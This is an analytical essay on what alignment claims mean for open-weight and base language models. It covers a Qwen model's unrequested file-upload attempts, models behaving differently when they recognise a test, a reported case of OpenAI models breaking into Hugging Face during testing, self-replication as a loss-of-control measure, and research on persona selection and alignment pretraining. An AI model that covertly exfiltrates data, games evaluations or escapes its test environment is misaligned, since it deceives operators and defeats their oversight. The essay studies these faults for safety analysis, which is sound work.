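Cohere found the fault by running the model and didn't need to examine its internal states. Public weights still helped considerably, because Cohere could cut the model off from the internet and other teams could check the finding on the same file within days. Older Qwen models also remain available for comparison, which is seldom true of a hosted model once the company has replaced it. The letter's signatories could fairly cite this as an example of many teams finding a fault together.

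A company that believed Qwen was aligned with its operator's intentions would have been wrong about those rare actions, whatever caused them. The cause matters more for a claim about values, because an upload left over from training is a mistake, while a planted one would mean the model was acting for someone else.

### What the weights don't reveal

Nobody has yet determined from the weights which of these it was. Cohere suggested that the behaviour might be a leftover from training, perhaps because Alibaba had failed to clean up data from the model's training environments. Alibaba could search its training records for the server's address and for tasks that rewarded uploading files to it. Outsiders can't, because they have only the trained weights. This also weakens the letter's comparison with open-source software, since someone who has the source code can read what the programmer told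 the computer to do.

Rare faults are hard to find even with unlimited access. If a fault occurs with probability p in each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 actions, a tester who watches 10,000 actions has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to watch about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. A careful company might test a model for a week, find nothing, and then see the fault repeatedly once thousands of people are using the model. More testers help because several teams can together run far more actions than one.

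Running more of the same test won't find a fault that appears only under conditions nobody tried. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the company Hirundo reported in October that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder changes with the client named in the system prompt. A tester who used one invented client throughout would have no reason to suspect that the code's security depended on the client.

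A model may also behave better because it recognises the test, and in every episode that Agarwal read, K3 wrote that it was being tested. Outsiders with access to the weights can partly correct for this. In the 2025 paper *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add certain annotations to its code when it thought it was being evaluated. By adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal states, they made it write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had planted this harmless habit themselves, so they knew what to look for. An outsider who tried the same method on K3 could see whether its behaviour changed, but would have trouble proving that the change showed how K3 acts when it believes the situation is real.

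Even developers, who have the weights, the training data and the people who chose it, haven't solved this. In an assessment of its own models' security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging". That is a problem for Amodei's proposal to use pre-release tests to determine how risky a model is. The tests may work well for hacking or biology, where they measure what a model can do, but they are likely to miss some alignment faults that people discover only later. It therefore matters what anyone can do about a fault after release.

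### Mending a model that people have already copied

If Alibaba trains the upload attempts out of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it can switch every customer of its own service to the new version at once. For everyone else it can only publish the new weights and a warning.

Suppose that people outside Alibaba run the model for 10 million actions a week, and 100 of those actions are upload attempts. If the holders responsible for 90% of the actions install the correction, attempts fall to 10 a week and stay there until the remaining holders update or stop using the model. Derivatives take longer to fix, because anyone who retrained the faulty version has to hear about the fault, then either repeat the work on the corrected version or repair their own copy. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of them.

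A developer can do a little to speed this up. Tse and colleagues suggest watching derivatives on public sites and sharing warnings across the industry. They also mention fingerprints, which are signals embedded in a model so that the developer can trace copies to their source, though these are harder to preserve in open models than in hosted ones. A developer can't use these methods to reach someone who downloaded the file and never returned to the model's page.

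Unlike a hosted service's customers, holders don't have to wait for the developer to fix a fault. A company can block outgoing connections from the machine that runs Qwen, and the model will still attempt uploads, but they will fail. Holders can also repair the model itself. Hirundo released a modified version of Qwen3-Coder, and another company, Interpretic AI, measured censorship in the Chinese answers of Qwen3.8-27B and then published a copy without the censorship on 31 October. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports finding no response from the Qwen team to either company's measurements as of 1 November.

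It had also found no outside replication. Each company measured a fault and offered a repaired model, so each had reason to make the fault look serious and the repair look good. A cautious user would also want someone to repeat the original model's safety tests on the repaired copy, in case the repair made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Outsiders can mend faults much more easily in open-source software than in a model's weights. A programmer who finds a fault in software can usually point to the lines responsible, correct them and send the change to the project's maintainers, who include it in the next version. A model's weights have no such lines, and someone who repairs a model by retraining it changes a great many numbers at once. Another team's repair of a different fault can't simply be added to the result. People can merge the two repaired models, but they can't be sure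 beforehand that both repairs will still work. The letter's claim about many teams is therefore stronger for finding faults than for fixing them.

### Does openness make loss of control worse?

Loss of control is the most serious fault that an alignment claim could conceal. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks because they lack evidence that openness makes it worse, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Developers who follow their framework would still suspend the release of a model that crossed one of its danger levels for loss of control, which it adopts from an earlier framework for all frontier models.

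The best-known cases of misalignment so far involve closed developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, an attack that Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* treats as a demonstration of misalignment. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent it. But closed developers also have the most capable models and give them some of the hardest tasks, so these cases don't show that openness is harmless. If an open model of the same strength had the same fault, its developer could not stop every copy.

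Tse and colleagues write that new, hard-to-predict behaviours emerge when many people fine-tune a model, which is one way openness might matter. They also count misalignment among the sources of threat that open release widens. Several measurements would help to show whether the danger is greater as a result.

| What to measure | Evidence that openness makes things worse | Evidence that it doesn't |
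|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions nobody asked for, in the same model on its developer's service and on private machines | They are more frequent on private machines | The rates are similar |
| The same actions in an original model and its most popular derivatives | Derivatives take them more often | Derivatives are no worse |
| How long people go on running a version with a known serious fault | Years | Weeks |
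| Whether an agent can set up further copies of itself without permission | Agents succeed more often when they can download their own weights | Lack of money and machines stops open and closed models alike |
| Faults in closed models that researchers found with methods developed on open ones | Few or none | Many, which would suggest that openness reduces the danger |

Researchers could carry out the second and fourth of these comparisons now, in sealed environments. The first and third are much harder, because someone running a private copy doesn't have to keep logs or report an incident, and may not notice one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. The absence of evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would be if someone could collect it. Companies that host open models for many customers could provide some evidence,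 since they can log what the models try to do.

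## Whether a base model can be called aligned

Cohere and Agarwal found faults in finished assistants. Some developers also publish the base model they built the assistant from, which has only learned to continue text. People mostly use "aligned" to describe how an assistant handles requests, so it isn't obvious that the word applies to a base model.

### One question in three settings

Suppose someone wants to know why their bread didn't rise, and puts the question to a base model in three ways.

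Someone using a base model might first write a baking question as the opening post on a forum, with a username and a complaint about a wasted Sunday. The model will probably continue with a reply from another member. That reply may sensibly ask how old the yeast is, or it may confidently blame the weather, since forums contain both good and bad advice. The model may then add a third member who argues with the second.

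If the question is a heading in a textbook on food chemistry, the model is more likely to write an impersonal paragraph about yeast, sugar and temperature, perhaps followed by a figure caption. If the question is number 4 in a list of exercises, the model is more likely to write question 5 than an answer.

Finally, they might write a sentence introducing a conversation between a member of the public and a helpful AI assistant, and then ask the question. The model will probably write a polite answer that lists a few causes. Unless the software stops it there, the model will often go on to write the person's next question, because it continues both sides of a conversation in the same way.

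The weights and the question stay the same, but the surrounding words change what kind of document this probably is, and therefore who is probably writing it. If the model blames the weather when writing as the forum member, it may still have learned the right explanation, and may give it when writing the textbook. It would also be odd to say the model had lied.

Developers can get a crude assistant out of a base model by writing a suitable prompt, without changing any weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites researchers who did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant ahead of the user's question.

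### A model that can voice anybody

Early writers on AI safety mostly discussed agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. One can ask whether any of these does what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* retells the writer Janus's September 2022 argument that language models like GPT are instead simulators. On this view, they can produce the text of an agent or an oracle when the prompt calls for one, without being one themselves.

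One reason not to use the word "aligned" for a base model at all is that the model continues text in whatever voice the prompt sets up. If someone types the first half of a con man's letter, the model will finish it in a con man's voice, and if they type half a sermon, it will continue as a preacher. In both cases the model is predicting text well. The dishonesty in the letter is the con man's, so it is not grounds for calling the model misaligned.

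All three senses of "aligned" are hard to apply to a base model. Whether the model refuses a request depends on which character is speaking at that point in the text. The model can't serve its user's intentions in the usual way, because its output isn't addressed to anyone. The person who typed half the letter might be a con man, a novelist or someone who trains bank staff, and pretraining did not give the model the task of finding out which. If "aligned" means having stable values, someone has to specify which character's values count.

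Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short story that the model completed, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The model wrote a believable story about a character who behaves badly.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, applies the same distinction to finished assistants. Developers started the assistant character from a very thin description, and the models filled in much of the rest. In a reply to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist writes that developers who train an assistant are always "making some guy with some set of traits", whether or not they think of it like that. If so, the character that people later call aligned doesn't exist yet when pretraining ends, or exists only as one possibility among very many.

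One objection is that people also voice many characters. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) points to improvisational actors and to people who speak differently in different company. We call an actor honest even if she plays a murderer. But her friends judge her by how she behaves offstage, and a base model has no obvious equivalent of offstage behavior, since every prompt puts it in some kind of document.

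The comparison with English is also imperfect because a base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and English does not. When a prompt doesn't specify a character, the model is much more likely to produce some characters than others. Researchers can measure these differences, which may matter a good deal to whoever trains the model next.

### Refusals that came before the assistant

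In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat models that other people had made from them.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, average | 48% | 3% |
| Chat models, average | 90% | 3% |

The base models refused harmful requests sixteen times as often as harmless ones, so they were not simply refusing everything. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot", so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

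These models may have been trained on other assistants' refusals, since Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web. Readers of the post also pointed out that developers don't train such models on raw web text alone. The pretraining data for the next Qwen generation included text written by Qwen 1.5 models and examples of instructions and answers, and Google filtered Gemma 2's data to remove unsafe material. A model trained on such data has already received part of an assistant's training before post-training starts, even if its developer calls it a base model.

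LLaMA is a useful check because nearly all its training text is older than ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, a chat model made from it, were long and moralising. In Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues found that the same pattern in the internal states controls refusal in both the chat model and the base model, so post-training had evidently strengthened an existing tendency. The match was much poorer in LLaMA. LLaMA is also less capable than the other two, which might explain some of the difference.

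The discussion under the post also gives results for Pythia, a 12-billion-weight model with well-documented training data. In a plain user-and-assistant format, it refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt also said that the assistant gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though often with replies that it couldn't do the task or didn't understand it.

Assistant transcripts probably explain much of the style of these refusals, and perhaps some of their frequency, but not why they happen at all, since human writing contains plenty of librarians, secretaries and shop assistants who decline to do something. One reader suggested that a base model would portray a "henchman" as having far fewer scruples than an "assistant", which seems right and would be easy to test.

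Base models also differ in how much refusal they have learned, and OLMo-3-7B had apparently learned very little before post-training. Pythia's refusal rate jumped from 13% to 100% when the prompt changed, so a refusal rate means little without the prompt that produced it. For a given prompt, though, a base model still tends to refuse or comply, and anyone who argues that "aligned" can't apply to it has to explain why this tendency shouldn't count.

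### What happens when a model reads about well-behaved AIs

Refusal is a narrow kind of behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way people write about AI affects how a model later behaves as an AI. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed, along with stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including news stories, lectures and film plots. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

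The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model was an AI designing its own successor and had to choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' stated values or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The researchers told the models that they were AI assistants and averaged the results over eight ways of presenting each question. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the documents.

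| What the base model had read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A coin toss would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are closer to indifference than to a preference for misaligned actions, though a model could also reach 45% by being consistently good on some subjects and bad on others. The 9% is a clear preference for the aligned action. The held-out questions matter most, because the model had read an average of 2,815 documents about each of the other questions and could partly have learned the answers. However, a single AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the held-out results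 show that the effect extends to new subjects, but not necessarily to a different kind of test.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training, with about 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power, which the invented documents had covered directly. The 25-point gap might have been smaller if post-training had targeted those problems too.

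The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has learned a clear concept of it. This bears on a disagreement about *the void*, where the commenter evhub agreed with nearly everything nostalgebraist wrote but doubted that talking about future alignment problems substantially affects models. The filtered model's lower scores are evidence against that doubt, though the filter also removed a lot of neutral text about AI. Adding bad examples throughout training had only a small and temporary effect, which supports the doubt, but when Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

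The good examples also worked when they were added late in training. A model given them only in the final 1% of its training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one given them throughout. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, or $40,000 at the $2 an hour that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, the last 1 billion tokens would cost less than $100, excluding the cost of writing the documents. Anyone who has a small base model could therefore afford to shift its tendencies in either direction.

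The extra documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The effect on behaviour survived further training on harmless material, but it didn't protect against the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause. The models were also small, answered multiple-choice questions, and hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining can give a model a tendency that ordinary post-training doesn't erase, but not that a model with 2.8 trillion weights would act on that tendency while operating someone's computer.

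### Does post-training pick a character or make one?

Marks and colleagues offer the "persona selection model" as an explanation for results like these. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Janus and nostalgebraist.

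Some of their evidence comes from the internal states of chat models, where researchers have found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent people who resemble an assistant. Other evidence is behavioural. When Marks and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 continue a thought that began by mentioning its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training probably didn't reward that answer, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

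The theory also explains why wording can change what a model learns from the same training example. Training on insecure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment if the prompts in the examples ask for such code. According to Marks and colleagues, somebody who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while somebody who does it on request is only following instructions, so the two sets of examples select different characters. (The findings that harmless preferences or the length of examples can produce similar effects fit this explanation less well.)

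If the theory is broadly right, a base model's tendencies matter because they determine which characters post-training can select and which are easiest to reach. The theory also explains why good behaviour in training may not establish that a model is aligned. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay points out that many different characters would give acceptable answers throughout post-training, including some that are only pretending. Pretraining data may influence which of these characters a developer ends up with.

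Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. One possibility is that the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Another is that the model has its own purposes and plays the Assistant only to serve them. In that case, even a thorough survey of a base model's characters would miss the main concern, which is the model's own purposes. They also warn that the internal patterns researchers can read today may disproportionately be those that carry over from pretraining, which would make the theory look better than it is.

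### A property that depends on the prompt

On a middle view, a base model can be called aligned or misaligned, but only under stated conditions. Solubility is a meaningful property in the same way. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, so a claim that it is soluble has to name the liquid. A claim that a base model is aligned has to name the prompts and the training that is supposed to turn the model into an assistant.

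Tice and colleagues define something close to the first half of this. Their "alignment prior" is the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour from which a base model draws when a prompt gives it a particular persona. One can write the chance of a harmful answer to a prompt x as

P(harm | x) = Σ P(c | x) · h(c, x)

Here c is a character the model might continue as, P(c | x) is the chance of that character given the prompt, and h(c, x) is how often the character would then give a harmful answer. Suppose the only characters are an expert who gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a careless amateur who does so 20% of the time and a crook who does so 90% of the time. In a forum post their chances might be 50%, 45% and 5%, so the model would give a harmful answer 14% of the time. With the same weights and characters, the chances in a dialogue with an assistant might be 95%, 4% and 1%, which would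 lower the rate to 2.7%.

Nobody can list a real model's characters, but a tester can estimate the left-hand side by choosing a set of prompts, sampling many continuations of each and counting the harmful ones. The tester should fix the prompts beforehand and include some unfavourable ones, since a developer who could choose the framing afterwards could get almost any score. Kissane and colleagues' Pythia result is a warning about this. It is also a reason to read the answers, because a model that claims not to understand a request isn't showing good judgement.

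The second half of the definition is how easily someone can train each character into the model. A tester could fine-tune some copies of the base model towards a helpful and honest assistant and others towards a deceptive one, and record how many examples each takes to reach a set score. Ideally, the helpful assistant would take few examples and the deceptive one many. Tice and colleagues ran a version of this test that fixed the amount of training and compared the results, which gave the 34% and 9% figures. A tester could also measure the model's internal states. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, and a tester could use these to check whether a trait such as flattery is unusually easy to evoke in a base model.

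A developer could truthfully report how often the base model gave harmful answers in, for example, 500 assistant dialogues and 500 forum threads, and how far those rates fell after a published post-training procedure. That claim is clumsy, but people who download the model could repeat the tests.

Alignment claims about assistants are conditional in the same way. Post-training makes one character very likely under almost every prompt, so people can usually leave the conditions unstated. But someone with the weights can make those conditions matter again by dropping the chat format or retraining the model. The difference between a base model and an assistant is therefore one of degree, though it is very large for anyone who uses the model as released.

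This also causes a problem for Hartford's proposal that each group should start from a model with no alignment and add its own values. A base model is the closest thing to such a starting point, but it already has tendencies that its developer may never have measured. If two groups used equally good training to give it different values, the training might work much better for one group than for the other.

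### Whether it is more candid to publish the base model

Moonshot released two versions of Kimi K2 in 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* recommends the base model to researchers and builders "who want full control for fine-tuning and custom solutions", and the post-trained Kimi-K2-Instruct for general chat. The release post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, describes the base model in the same words. In this description, Moonshot says what the model is for but promises nothing about how it behaves.

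Publishing a base model without calling it aligned is arguably more candid than publishing only an assistant and calling it aligned, because the developer isn't advertising a protection that it knows strangers can remove. Someone who downloads the assistant may rely on its refusals, while someone who downloads a base model to build on should know that the safety work still has to be done.

Refusal training that is easy to remove still protects people who use the model unchanged. A school that put Kimi-K2-Instruct behind a chat window would get whatever refusals Moonshot had trained in. If it used the base model by mistake, it would get an unpredictable mixture of refusals, forum arguments and compliance. The base model therefore gives such users less protection, even if its developer describes it honestly.

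For people who intend harm, publishing both versions probably makes less difference. They can already get a fluent assistant without refusals by removing the refusals from the Instruct version, usually for much less than it would cost to train a good assistant from the base. The exception is someone who wants an assistant with a very different character, such as one that deceives its users, and would rather not work against Moonshot's post-training. Honest builders can also use the base to create a different character, and researchers can compare the two versions. Kissane and colleagues needed both versions of each model to tell which refusals came from post-training.

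The base model also affects more people than the few who use it directly, because developers build other models from it. According to Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. That is nearly as many as the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train the base model, so the further training might well have changed its tendencies. Other developers will usually add far less, so their models are more likely to inherit the base model's tendencies.

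For those builders, "base" can mislead much as "aligned" can. It suggests that the model was trained only on raw web text, but a base model's training data may include assistant transcripts, instructions with model answers or text filtered for safety. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* records that Moonshot published the base weights but only parts of its training code. If someone found that Kimi-K2-Base refused half of all harmful requests, they couldn't tell from the weights alone whether it had learned to refuse from human writing, from ChatGPT's answers or from examples Moonshot added on purpose.

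A developer that wants credit for candour about a base model should say what kinds of assistant text went into pretraining and publish how often the model behaves harmfully on a fixed set of prompts. Releasing a base model without this information avoids a false promise about safety, but it leaves the next developer to discover the model's tendencies by accident, possibly after building a product on it.
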